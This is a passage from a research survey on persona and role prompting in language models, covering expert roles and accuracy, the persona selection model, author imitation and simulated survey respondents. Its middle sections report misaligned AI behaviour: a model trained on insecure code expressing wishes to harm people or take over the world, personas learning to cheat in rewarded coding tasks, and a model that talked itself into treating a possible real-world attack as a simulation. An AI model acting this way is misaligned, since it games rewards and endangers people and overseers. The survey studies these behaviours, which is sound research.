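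Roles also greatly improved performance on some questions and greatly worsened it on others, but these changes mostly cancelled out over the whole exam. Getting a better answer after adding a role to one prompt is therefore very weak evidence that roles help.

### Testing the conclusion

Every condition in the Wharton experiment, including the baseline, told the model that it was "a very intelligent assistant", so the experiment measured what naming an expertise adds to that instruction. An earlier study, *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (2023), compared 162 personas with a control that had no persona, using 2,410 factual questions and four families of open models. The personas generally had no effect or a small negative one. Their effects varied so much between questions that the researchers could not reliably identify the best role in advance.

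The Wharton study would also probably have missed a true gain of one or two points. The 95% interval for the engineer's gain on Gemini 2.0 Flash ran from 3.3 to 14.8 points. Asking each question 25 times reduces the randomness in a model's answers, but 300 questions are still a small sample of possible questions.

All six models date from 2024 or 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them. If a stronger model's default answers use more of its knowledge, an expert role should help it even less. Lennart Meincke, one of the researchers, told the magazine Knowledge at Wharton that people had expected personas to help when language models first came out, "but it matters less today". This trend is plausible, but six models from two years can't establish it.

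A multiple-choice exam also can't measure most of what a role might change, such as how a doctor explains a risk to a patient. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead gave GPT-4o mini 1,140 open-ended questions in six fields, including medicine, law and finance. They compared no role with a general expert role and with a detailed role that a retrieval system and a second model chose to suit each question. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the answers from 1 to 5 without being told which prompt had produced them.

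| Role in the prompt | Accuracy | Depth of expertise | Clarity | Average of six scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.05 | 3.64 | 4.90 | 4.39 |
| General expert | 4.05 | 3.82 | 4.72 | 4.37 |
| Role chosen to suit the question | 4.01 | 3.92 | 4.55 | 4.38 |

The roles made answers seem more expert but harder to read, and accuracy stayed level or fell slightly. Answers with a chosen role were longer, with more caveats and technical terms. This helped a little when the user wanted advice, raising the average score from 4.38 to 4.40, but the average fell from 4.44 to 4.32 when the user wanted an explanation. A language model used as a judge may score technical vocabulary as depth, so the gain in expertise could be smaller than it looks.

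*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) describes a small test in which a model had to solve a puzzle about a car wash, to which the right answer is to drive there. The model failed all 20 times without a role and all 20 times with an expert adviser's role, though the role made its replies longer. When the researchers added a set structure for the reasoning, it succeeded 17 times out of 20. The instruction that helped was about how to work on the problem, though one puzzle can't support a general rule.

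### Reports of large gains and losses

Two studies from 2026 found much larger effects, in opposite directions. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) tested small open models on MMLU, an exam with four options per question. The table compares each model's default prompt with an expert role matched to the subject, and with the average over all 12 personas, suitable or not.

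| Model | Default | Matching expert | Average of all personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 69.0% | 66.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1% | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6% | 34.4% | 35.1% |

Longer descriptions of the expert did more harm. In one comparison, accuracy fell from 71.6% to 68.0% with the shortest description and to 66.3% with the longest. Hu and colleagues suggest that giving the model a role puts it into an instruction-following mode, which interferes with recalling facts.

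That explanation can't account for the largest losses. When Llama was told it was the matching expert, its score on the social-science questions fell from 77.3% to 21.8%. A model that had lost access to its knowledge could still get about 25% by guessing. The role had probably changed the form of the replies, so that the model favoured certain letters or the scoring program failed to recognise its answers. Llama also lost 4.4 points when its system prompt (the standing instruction that comes before a conversation) was left blank. The role itself is a more believable cause of the smaller losses in the other models.

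The same roles improved some behaviours that post-training teaches. With a "Safety Monitor" persona, a model refused 70.9% of harmful requests on one test, up from 53.2%. On MT-Bench, which scores written replies out of 10, long expert roles raised scores for writing and information extraction but lowered them for coding. Qwen's coding score fell from 7.40 to 6.75, but the stated margins of 0.58 and 1.0 make that result uncertain.

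Hu and colleagues also found that the models with the most training in following system prompts lost the most on MMLU and gained the most in refusals. As noted earlier, instruction training also made FLAN-T5 respond more to the prompt than T5 did. Whether a role helps or hurts, it seems to act on what post-training added.

Two of their models, the ones with "R1" in their names, had learned from a stronger model's written-out reasoning. On MT-Bench, every persona improved these models' scores for reasoning, coding and science, and an expert in the matching field helped no more than a random one. Most of the reasoning examples the models had learned from covered those three subjects. The researchers concluded that any long introduction triggered the learned reasoning, so the expert's identity hardly mattered.

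Since roles helped with some requests and hurt with others, Hu and colleagues trained a small switch to tell the two kinds of request apart. The model answered each practice request with and without a role, then compared the two answers in both orders. When the answer with the role won both times, they trained an add-on to the network to produce such answers without the role. The switch used this add-on for about 6% of MMLU questions but for roughly three-quarters of safety prompts. Qwen's MMLU score stayed at 71.7%, and its average over all the tests rose from 71.8 to 73.5.

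Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on seven sets of questions, combining an expert role with an instruction to think step by step. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* reports gains of up to 44 percentage points. The largest gain matches the result for Gemma 3 12B on AQuA-RAT, a set of algebra problems with five options each. The model scored 23.2% when told only to think step by step, and 67.3% when also given a role.

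The model scored close to the 20% that guessing gives on AQuA-RAT. Without any role, the same model solved over 85% of the word problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. It evidently could do arithmetic, so its low AQuA-RAT score probably reflects how the scoring program read its answers. The program looked for the first piece of the reply that fitted the answer format, such as a capital letter from A to E. A role that changes the layout of a reply can therefore change the score without changing the mathematics.

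There were also large losses, such as Phi-4's fall from 73.2% to 40.0% on the science questions of OpenBookQA. On GSM8K, where the answer is a number, adding a role changed the scores of nine models, including Gemma 3 and GPT-4o, by at most 2.5 points from each model's better score without a role. GPT-4o's gain on AQuA-RAT, from 72% to 80%, is harder to dismiss, although the researchers chose its role by trying all eight on a smaller model with the same test.

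Some reports are more favourable to expert roles. *Principled Personas* (2025) found that they often improved performance or made no difference, and only occasionally lowered it. But irrelevant details, such as the persona's name or a colour, frequently lowered performance, even in the largest models. A name doesn't indicate ability, so part of a role's effect on accuracy has nothing to do with expertise.

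### Why a role can hide knowledge but not add it

*R$^2$A* (2026) splits the effect of a role into *selection*, meaning which persona the model adopts, and *realization*, meaning how well it can perform that persona. In simplified form:

P(reply | task, role) = sum over personas of [ P(persona | task, role) × P(reply | task, persona) ]

This is the earlier sum over sources, with personas in place of sources. The role affects only the first factor, the probability of each persona. The second factor, the probability of an answer given a persona, depends on the network's parameters, which a prompt doesn't change. If the model can't work out an answer under any persona, choosing a different persona won't produce it.

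Suppose a model can solve 70 questions on a 100-question exam, and its default persona gets 68 of them right. Apart from lucky guesses, an expert persona can add at most two correct answers, while a toddler persona can lose all 68.

Marks and colleagues make a similar point with a character in a story who states that water boils at 50°C. The story's author may know this is false and want the character to be wrong, or may not know. An author can always write a character who knows less than the author does, but can't make a character reliably right about something the author doesn't know.

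Telling a model that it is an expert can draw out ability it doesn't use by default, but can't give it new ability. A base model may be able to write better code than it usually does, as Codex was, so a cue that points to a skilled programmer can help a great deal. Post-training has already closed much of that gap for a chat assistant, at least on the kinds of task that developers reward, so the same cue has less to add. An instruction to reason in steps can help in a different way, because each step becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next one.

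A model also needs skill to hide knowledge that its character lacks. Hu and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark in which models failed to simulate characters whose performance was the opposite of the models' own. A model playing a four-year-old may still pick the right answer to a chemistry question.

When a role lowers accuracy, the score alone doesn't show how. Marks and colleagues imagine a network with two personas, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the network to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn a version of Alice who lies or switch to Bob, who really doesn't know, and the reply would be the same. In either case, the network may still have computed the right answer, as the arithmetic networks of Joshi and colleagues did.

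### The persona selection model

The Alice and Bob example comes from a wider account of chat assistants, which Marks, Lindsey and Olah call the *persona selection model*. Its main claims are that next-token training teaches a network to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people and fictional machines, and that post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant, while staying roughly within the range of characters the network could already simulate. The Assistant's traits therefore predict much of what a chat product will do.

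Some of the behavioural evidence comes from training that had surprisingly broad effects. A model trained to write insecure code also expressed wishes to harm people or take over the world. Another model, trained on archaic bird names, answered as if it were the 19th century, for example by stating that the United States has 38 states. On this account, training on a reply makes the Assistant more like the kind of character who would write it. Someone who slips security holes into code may be malicious, and someone who uses archaic bird names may live in the 19th century.

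In a variation of the first result, the user's messages in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code, and the model did not become broadly malicious. Writing bad code on request shows only that the Assistant is obliging. The same reasoning may explain why expert roles do so little for accuracy. When a user asks the Assistant to answer as a physicist, any obliging assistant would use physicists' language, whether or not it knew more physics.

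These explanations came after the results, which makes them less convincing than predictions would be. If training on insecure code had left the model harmless, a defender could have explained that too, by pointing out that most people who write such code are just careless. The opposite result would have been harder to explain for the bird names, because few present-day writers use them.

Other behaviour seems to come from human characters in the training text. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, while running a vending business, told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Developers had no obvious reason to reward either statement during training.

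Evidence from inside the networks also supports this. In GPT-4o, researchers found an internal feature that became more active after harmful training and controlled much of the resulting bad behaviour. The same feature responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Another group found a direction in several models' internal states that separates the Assistant from other characters. The base models already had this direction, and in them it seemed to represent helpful, professional people. Moving a post-trained model's internal state away from the Assistant along this direction made the model respond as if it were not an AI.

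*Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that base models encode emotion in text as well as their instruction-trained versions do, and presents this as support for the persona selection model. The finding supports the claim that post-training reuses existing concepts, but it doesn't show that a persona controls the output, because a network organised differently could reuse the same concepts. Marks and colleagues acknowledge a related bias, since features from the first stage of training may be easier for researchers to find.

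Their own experiments also give reasons to doubt that the account is complete. In one, the model had to continue a user's message rather than reply to it. The message promised a harmless task if a coin came up heads and a request to help poison a city's water if it came up tails. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%, whereas its base model usually gave them about equal chances. A model that only predicted the user's text should also have given them near-equal chances. The Assistant's preferences may have affected the lines the model predicted for other characters, or post-training may have given the network a preference that belongs to no character.

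Marks and colleagues leave open whether the network has goals of its own. At one extreme, it only runs the simulation, and all the goals belong to the Assistant. At the other, it has its own goals and plays the Assistant to serve them. They are confident that personas are an important part of how assistants behave, but not that personas explain all of that behavior, or that they will explain as much once models get more post-training.

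### Reinforcement learning and the critics

The strongest criticism concerns reinforcement learning, which rewards successful results whether or not any character in the corpus would have produced them. Networks that started from random parameters have learned superhuman chess and Go this way, with no human games to imitate. Marks and colleagues accept that such training can produce goal-directed behaviour without a persona, but they expect it to reuse personas in language models because the network already has them and they fit most of what developers reward. Their impression, which they didn't measure, is that the account predicted behaviour no less well during 2025, even as post-training grew substantially.

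*RL creates split personas*, an online essay, accepts the persona account of ordinary post-training but argues that heavy reinforcement learning then splits the Assistant into different personas. If cheating earns rewards in some difficult coding tasks, the model learns both that cheating is acceptable in general and that it is acceptable in tasks like these. Training in other situations cancels the general lesson but leaves much of the narrower one. The model then adopts whichever persona earned rewards in the current kind of situation, along with that persona's beliefs.

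The essay's example is a hacking incident that Anthropic reported. Claude Mythos 5 noted that publishing a software package would be an attack if the model were on the real internet, and then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. The essay contains no new experiments and calls its account far from proven. If the account is right, the kind of task may affect a model's behavior more than a role in the prompt does. An exam question could bring out the habits that earned rewards on exam questions, whether the user asks for a physicist or a poet. This would fit the results for the two R1 models, for which any persona worked about as well as the right one.

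*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* describes a kind of reasoning that hardly needs a persona. A model can produce a candidate answer, write "wait", produce another, and choose the best after several rounds. Reinforcement learning improves both the search and the choice. A persona can still influence which candidates the model produces and which one it chooses. For instance, a friendly robot on its way to the coffee machine would reject a plan that involved kicking a baby out of the way. But when a physics question has one correct answer, friendliness or a professional manner has much less influence on the choice.

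The essay's larger argument is about systems far more capable than people. The training text contains no examples of such systems, so training would have to extend the Assistant beyond any character the network has seen, and its values might not develop as a person's would. In the discussion of *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, one argument is that rewards will favour reasoning better than almost any human's, and so weaken the parts of the network that predict human writers. One reply is that this confuses the network with the persona, since on the persona account only the persona has values. Even if that is right, the network could still get better at solving problems in ways that depend little on any character.

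Sinha and colleagues found that planted errors did not affect models that reason before answering, as the critics would expect. But those models differed from the others in more than their rewards. A cleaner test would train copies of one model in different ways and give each copy the same expert and low-knowledge roles. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) uses this kind of design, comparing reinforcement learning on checkable answers with training on worked examples and on a stronger model's output. It concludes that a model's sensitivity to personas is closely linked to its post-training, and proposes a way to reward correct answers while preserving the model's ability to play personas.

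## Asking for the voice of an author or a social group

Researchers can check a model's imitation of an author or a social group more directly than its reply to "You are a world-class physicist", which doesn't refer to any particular physicist. They can compare the imitation with the author's books or with survey answers from members of the group. In these comparisons, imitations of authors kept many habits of the model's ordinary writing, and simulated members of a group usually agreed with each other more than real members do.

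### Imitating Hemingway and Mary Shelley

Stylometry measures writing style by counting features such as word frequencies and sentence lengths. In one stylometric experiment, GPT-4o wrote 45 short stories on nine themes found in both Ernest Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea* and Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, such as isolation and the consequences of ambition. Nine prompts gave only the theme. Eighteen added an instruction to imitate Hemingway or Shelley. The other eighteen included a 15,000-word passage from one of the two novels and an instruction to analyse its style before writing.

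In the table, vocabulary variety is the number of different words as a percentage of all words, measured over stretches of 1,000 words.

| Text | Words per sentence | Letters per word | Vocabulary variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, theme only | 15.0 | 4.72 | 44.0 |
| Hemingway's novel | 14.2 | 3.84 | 34.6 |
| GPT-4o, told to imitate Hemingway | 13.5 | 4.49 | 47.8 |
| GPT-4o, given a Hemingway passage | 13.0 | 4.29 | 42.7 |
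| Shelley's novel | 41.5 | 4.42 | 44.3 |
| GPT-4o, told to imitate Shelley | 17.7 | 4.71 | 45.6 |
| GPT-4o, given a Shelley passage | 19.8 | 4.53 | 38.6 |

When told to imitate Hemingway, GPT-4o shortened its sentences but used a more varied vocabulary than usual, although Hemingway's is much less varied. Readers know Hemingway for short sentences, so the model may have been imitating his reputation more than his prose. The sample passage brought word length about halfway to Hemingway's, but vocabulary variety stayed much closer to GPT-4o's default. When the model imitated Shelley, the sample passage lengthened its sentences only slightly and moved its vocabulary variety further from hers.

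The experiment also compared the texts by their 1,000 most frequent words. The two novels clustered together, apart from all of GPT-4o's stories, even though their styles are very different. An automatic classifier was then used to distinguish the two authors and the five kinds of GPT-4o story, using four sets of features in turn: measures of complexity and readability, common words and letter sequences, numerical representations of word meaning, and counts of words linked to emotions and thought processes. It was right 80% to 84% of the time and almost always recognised the real novels.

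The stories written from sample passages were closer to the authors' writing than those written from instructions alone, but they still overlapped considerably with GPT-4o's generic writing. This evidence comes from one model and one book by each author, and other styles may be easier or harder to copy.

### Imitating ordinary people

Famous authors are unusual targets because the training text probably contains both their books and a lot of commentary on them. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) instead tested six models on 100 Amazon reviewers. Each prompt contained three reviews by one person, each about 700 words long, and asked for a new review of another type of product. Some prompts gave only brief instructions, while others gave detailed advice on style and told the model not to copy.

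Gupta and Ishihara judged the imitations with a neural network that places texts by the same writer close together. They chose the cut-off distance that best separated pairs of reviews by the same person from pairs by different people, and counted an imitation as successful if its distance from the imitated person's writing was below it.

| Texts compared | Average distance | Counted as the same author |
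|---|---|---|
| Two reviews by one person | 0.20 | |
| Reviews by two different people | 0.37 | |
| Gemini 3 Pro and its target | 0.30 | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and its target | 0.38 | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.2 and its target | 0.45 | 0% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 and its target | 0.48 | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast and its target | 0.49 | 1.5% |

The imitations, except Gemini's, were on average at least as far from the target's reviews as a stranger's review would be. Gemini did better largely by copying. Its reviews contained 743 sentences that exactly matched sentences in the samples, or 690 when the prompt included an instruction not to copy. Two sets of reviews by the same people had only 58 such matches. In one case, Gemini reused a reviewer's sentence about buying a Proctor-Silex and replaced the brand name with "off-brand torture device".

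QUIP-Score, which measured quotation from Wikipedia, counted verbatim copying as success. When the goal is to imitate style, copying makes a model look more capable than it is, so a distance score needs a separate check for reused sentences. Gupta and Ishihara also picked reviewers with unusually consistent styles, and the more consistent ones were easier to imitate, so the success rates would probably be lower for most people. Human readers may still be easier to fool than this software, since readers in some other experiments failed to notice that a model had written an imitation.

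Models sometimes succeed in continuing a style. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, gave models the first 500 words of texts from many genres and compared the continuations with what the human writers wrote next. Most models shifted the text in similar directions, for example from an involved, conversational style toward an informational one. But some reproduced the original style very closely, and most could fairly easily keep a text as narrative as it had been.

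### What to tell the model about an author

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Individualized Cognitive Simulation in Large Language Models*, compared prompts that gave different kinds of information about an author. They asked seven models to continue five novels by well-known writers such as Stephen King and Suzanne Collins. The novels came out after the models did, so the models could not have memorised them. Every prompt included the opening chapters, and most added information such as the author's biography, a personality profile, a summary of the writing's features, or a list of metaphors the author used to describe abstract ideas.

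GPT and human readers rated the results. The biography and personality profile helped little and sometimes made the continuation worse when combined with other information. A fact about an author's education helps identify who is writing, but it is little guide to how that person builds a sentence. The best prompts combined the summary of features with the list of metaphors, both drawn from the opening chapters. Even with these prompts, the models copied the authors' language better than their story structure.

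Giving the model more of the author's text helps only up to a point. *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that imitation was best with five excerpts from each author, in tests with up to 20. Extra excerpts may repeat information the model already has, or make the prompt too long for it to use well.

Developers can instead train the model further on an author's books. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) compares this method with prompting on excerpts in the styles of 50 authors. The researchers prompted three models and also trained GPT-4o on books by 30 of the living authors. The training used 583 times as many tokens as the prompts.

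*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) gives indirect evidence that a prompt leaves much of the model's default style in place, which agrees with the stylometric results. For prompted models, experts' ratings of writing quality had a correlation of 0.64 with their ratings of faithfulness to the author. After further training, the correlation fell to 0.39. The researchers attribute the stronger correlation to clichés and other signs of machine writing in the prompted texts, which they say lowered both ratings.

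### Simulated survey respondents

To simulate a survey, researchers give the model a description of a person, such as a 45-year-old Protestant from Ohio who votes Republican, followed by a question and its possible answers. They repeat this for many descriptions and compare the model's answers with those of real people who fit the descriptions.

Argyle and colleagues popularised this method with GPT-3 in *Out of One, Many* (2022). They called the simulated groups "silicon samples" and, according to *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026), based the descriptions on the backstories of real survey participants. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) says they reported that GPT-3 could reproduce the direction of several differences in US political attitudes. This is a fairly weak test, because a model can get the direction right while greatly exaggerating the difference.

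In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) used US opinion polls to build OpinionQA, a set of questions on subjects from abortion to automation. They compared models' answers with those of 60 demographic groups and found substantial differences. Describing a group in the prompt brought the models' answers only modestly closer to that group's. People aged 65 or over and widowed people were among the groups that the models' default answers reflected worst, but the researchers did not test whether a prompt could steer a model toward an age group.

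### Matching a group's whole distribution

*Distributional alignment* means that a model gives each answer as often as the real group does. If 60% of a group would answer yes to a question and 40% would answer no, a model that always answers yes matches the majority but wrongly portrays the group as unanimous.

Researchers often measure the difference between two distributions of answers with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have no answers in common. They calculate it by averaging the two distributions and measuring how far each one is from that average.

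| Model's answers, yes to no | Names the majority? | Divergence from 60/40 |
|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | Yes | 0 |
| 50/50 | Tie | 0.007 |
| 40/60 | No | 0.03 |
| 100/0 | Yes | 0.24 |

By this measure, a model that gets the majority wrong can describe the group much better than one that gets it right.

The best way to predict individuals' answers differs from the best way to represent the group. Suppose 60% of a group would answer yes to a question. A model that always answers yes will match a randomly chosen member 60% of the time. A model that answers yes at random 60% of the time and no otherwise reflects the group's split, but will match only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%, of the time. Training that rewards the single best answer therefore favors a model that misrepresents the group.

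Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, measured both kinds of accuracy using two large surveys, the General Social Survey on attitudes in the United States and the World Values Survey on values in 63 countries. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models the demographic details of real respondents. They used two versions of the prompt, one instructing the model to give a single answer as the respondent and the other to estimate how likely each answer was.

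For comparison, Chen and colleagues made a lookup table that gave the most common answer among real people with similar details. They built it from different respondents, so it could not simply contain the right answers.

| Measure | US attitudes | Values in 63 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Individual answers correct, lookup table | 58.9% | 38.8% |
| Individual answers correct, models giving one answer | 49.6% to 58.7% | 17.0% to 24.9% |
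| Divergence from the population, models giving one answer | 0.06 to 0.09 | 0.23 to 0.38 |
| Divergence from the population, models estimating probabilities | 0.01 to 0.02 | 0.04 to 0.05 |

(The last figure leaves out the smaller Llama, which mostly gave unusable replies to that prompt.)

None of the models predicted individuals better than the table did. They described the whole population much better when they estimated probabilities than when they answered as one person at a time, so they had information about how opinions varied that they didn't use when answering as individuals. To learn how a group is divided, it is probably better to ask a model for percentages than to have it simulate a thousand members.

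### Stereotyped and too uniform

Two criticisms of simulated surveys seem to conflict. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2024) tested four models against 3,200 participants with 16 demographic identities and concluded that models portray groups as flatter than they are. Chen and colleagues found that models exaggerate the link between who people are and what they think. Both can be true if "flat" means that the members of a group are portrayed as too alike.

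They measured that link by the share of all variation in answers that comes from differences between groups:

share explained by group = variation between groups ÷ (variation between groups + variation within groups)

Suppose two groups of equal size split 60/40 and 40/60 on a yes-or-no question. Group membership then explains only 4% of the variation, because most of the disagreement is within each group. If a model always gives each group's majority answer, group membership explains 100% of the variation in the model's answers, and the groups look like opposites because the model has made each one too uniform.

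In the US survey, political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in people's confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in the models' answers. For attitudes to gender roles, the figures were about 10% for people and between 60% and 69% for the models. These were extreme cases, and the typical exaggeration with the single-answer prompt was between 3 and 14 percentage points, depending on the model and survey. But the exaggeration occurred for most combinations of question and group, and more capable models were no better. Asking for probabilities did not remove it.

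Such errors could mislead a company or campaign that uses simulated people to choose an audience. When Chen and colleagues checked which group the models identified as holding an opinion most strongly, the models were wrong in 50% to 72% of cases. In up to 41% of cases from the World Values Survey, the models also showed a large difference between groups that barely differed in reality. The study used only about 100 respondents for each question and is still under peer review, so the exact rates may change.

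*Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025) found the same lack of variety outside opinion surveys, when it tested 34 models on a word-fluency task. Many models produced a plausible average number of words, but none showed the full range of human performance, and neither did combinations of several models. *Composable Parametric Demographic Injection for Values Survey Simulation* (2026) found that several ways of simulating World Values Survey respondents put most of their predictions on a few answers.

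One cause of the uniform answers is missing information. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) points out that a model can't distinguish between people with the same demographic details. In a health survey, for instance, two people of the same age and income may differ in their tastes in food or their cooking skills. Missing details can't explain all of the uniformity, though, because a model could still represent that uncertainty by varying its answers, as a well-calibrated base model would.

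### Writing by a group and writing about it

When a prompt describes a social group, a model may reproduce what other people write about that group rather than what its members would say. For example, farmers discussing a new tractor rarely start by saying they are farmers, but journalists and politicians who write about farmers use the word often. The phrase "according to Wikipedia" raised the same problem.

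Suppose that 60% of farmers support some policy and 40% oppose it, while outsiders who describe farmers' opinions say 95% of the time that farmers support it. If farmers wrote only one-fifth of the texts that resemble the prompt and outsiders wrote the rest, the best prediction would give support a probability of 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.95, or 88%. A model that had learned its training text well would therefore overstate farmers' support for the policy.

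The exaggerated differences that Chen and colleagues found fit this explanation, but they would also appear if the model had learned the group's real opinions and always gave the most common one. Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking outsiders to guess a group's answers and checking whether the model's errors resemble theirs. A model that only picked the group's most common answer should not repeat outsiders' mistakes about which answer is most common.

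Even a model that drew only on a group's own writing could misrepresent the group. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) notes that training text comes from the subset of people who write in public, and that they choose what to say. Surveys also try to reach people who would never post an opinion online.

### Spectrum Tuning

Post-training makes the lack of variety worse. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 on seven sets of questions. Most sets concerned how people's answers vary, and one involved random draws from an urn. The instruction-tuned model matched the target distribution less closely than its base model in 20 of the 21 comparisons, the exception being Llama on the urn task.

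A chat assistant learns to give one good answer, so it puts most of its probability on a single option. Under the persona selection model, the answer also comes from the Assistant playing a member of the group, so the Assistant's own preferences may affect it.

Sorensen and colleagues developed a different kind of post-training to address this. They collected more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, including opinion surveys, personal preferences and random numbers. Each training example has a task description followed by several outputs in random order. Often, the outputs are one person's answers to different questions. The training penalises the model only for bad predictions of the outputs.

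When predicting the first answer, the model usually has only the description, so it does best by spreading its probability over all the likely answers. By the fifth, it has seen four answers from the same person or process and can narrow its prediction. The method therefore trains the model both to represent the variety in a group and to adapt to an individual, without rewarding any one answer as the best.

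Spectrum Tuning matched the target distributions better than the base model did in 10 of the 21 comparisons, about equally well in 10, and worse in one. The table gives averages over the three model families. The last two columns come from other tasks with many correct answers, where each model produced 100 outputs.

| Version of the model | Divergence from target | Different correct outputs, description only | Different correct outputs, with three examples |
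|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.083 | 5.8 | 44.2 |
| Instruction-tuned | 0.228 | 11.7 | 20.7 |
| Spectrum-tuned | 0.069 | 36.7 | 49.2 |

The base models look better on divergence than they would be in practice, because the researchers calculated it only over the valid answers. Without examples, the base models put about half of their probability on other text. Spectrum-tuned models put over 90% on valid answers, so their advantage is larger than it appears in the first column.

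In the same experiments, instruction tuning often made models worse at adapting to examples in the prompt. It significantly reduced accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons, most of which involved people's individual judgements and preferences, and increased it in 7. On ordinary tests of ability, it helped more often than it hurt. That may be why a model that answers exam questions well can be bad at predicting what a particular person would say. Spectrum-tuned models generally did worse than instruction-tuned ones on the ability tests, so they can't simply replace a chat assistant.

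### Giving the model a fuller background

Defenders of simulated respondents can reply that a few demographic labels describe a person poorly. Kang (2026) argues in *User Simulation via Language Models* that many reported failures come from asking a chat assistant to play a role, and recommends giving a base model a life story instead. A base model can treat the story as text that a real person wrote and predict that person's next answer.

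Kang had base models write these stories in reply to open questions such as "Tell me about yourself". Kang then estimated how likely each simulated author was to have particular traits, such as a certain age or income, and paired real survey participants with stories. Each match was scored by multiplying the probabilities that the simulated author had the participant's traits, so a story with a 0.8 chance of matching someone's age group and a 0.5 chance of matching their income would score 0.4.

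With these stories in the prompt, base models matched answers to Pew Research Center surveys more closely, and responded more consistently, than with earlier kinds of persona. The match also improved for under-represented groups. In later work, Kang used longer stories in the form of interviews to test whether a simulated member of a political party would answer as real members do, or as their opponents imagine they would. The models reproduced several patterns found in real partisans, including their exaggerated ideas of how the other side sees them. This is some evidence that a fuller background can help a model avoid stereotypes.

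The stories were invented, so they contain no new facts about the survey participants. They probably help by making simulated people with the same demographic details differ from one another, and by resembling first-person writing more than a list of labels does. They can't correct the model's errors about a group if its training text contained no better information.

Giving the model real information about each person can help more than giving it demographic details alone. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* describes a study of attitudes to retirement in which each simulated person received a real respondent's answers to other survey questions. On all four scales, these simulated people gave more varied answers than those with only demographic details. They also reproduced a more complicated pattern in which three characteristics acted together, but they did not reproduce the simpler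 effects for willingness to take risks, which the demographic version did. The researchers had removed only the answer being predicted, so some of the remaining answers may have been strong clues to it.

This approach also requires a survey or interview with the people the model is supposed to replace. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports that such data improve simulations, whether included in prompts or used for further training, but that models still have trouble reproducing how a person's opinions fit together. In one of the studies it reviews, simulated philosophers' answers to different questions were too strongly related. In another, a standard statistical method for linking answers to different questions matched the best simulated respondents without using a language model.

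## Asking for an answer from another date

A period can also be a source, since a news report from 2012 covers different facts and concerns than one from 2022. A prompt that names a past date should therefore make the model more likely to write as people did then.

People who test forecasting methods often want a model to answer as if from a past date, so they can compare a prediction based on what people knew then with what happened. Otherwise they have to ask about future events and wait, sometimes for years. Literary scholars are interested too, because they can't run experiments on people who have died. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (Wilkens, 2026) gives the example of rerunning the twentieth century without James Joyce to see how modernism might have developed.

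Both uses require the model to write in the style of the period and to answer without using knowledge of later events, but a prompt does not remove that knowledge from its parameters.

Next-token prediction should teach a model, to some extent, to leave out events that happened after a document's date. No article from 2018 mentions the COVID-19 pandemic, so a model that recognises a 2018 article predicts it better by giving mentions of the pandemic almost no probability. But many documents in the corpus carry no date, and post-training rewards correct answers, which are usually the up-to-date ones.

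### Direct and indirect questions

*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested whether a prompt can give a chat model an earlier *knowledge cutoff*, the date after which it has no information. The main prompt stated that the model's memory ended on 31 December of a certain year and that it had never learned anything later. The researchers used three sets of questions:

- The 675 factual questions ask directly about something that a later event changed. One, with a cutoff of 2020, asks whether TikTok is accessible in India, where the answer changed from yes to no that year.
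- The 303 semantic questions ask for the meaning of a word that is new or has changed. With a cutoff around 2010, "TikTok" should mean the sound of a clock.
- The 689 counterfactual questions depend on a later event without mentioning it. One asks for the year of the Tokyo Olympics, with a cutoff of 2018. The expected answer is 2020, the scheduled year, although the pandemic delayed the Games until 2021.

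The table compares the average for three ordinary chat models (DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.1-405B and GPT-4o) with two models that reason before answering.

| Type of question | Three chat models | DeepSeek-R1 | OpenAI o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 82.5% | 84.1% | 89.9% |
| Semantic | 70.0% | 66.7% | 56.8% |
| Counterfactual | 19.2% | 72.3% | 47.8% |

The semantic scores are less impressive than they look. A definition passed if the cutoff prompt moved it closer to the older meaning by any amount, so random changes would pass about half the time.

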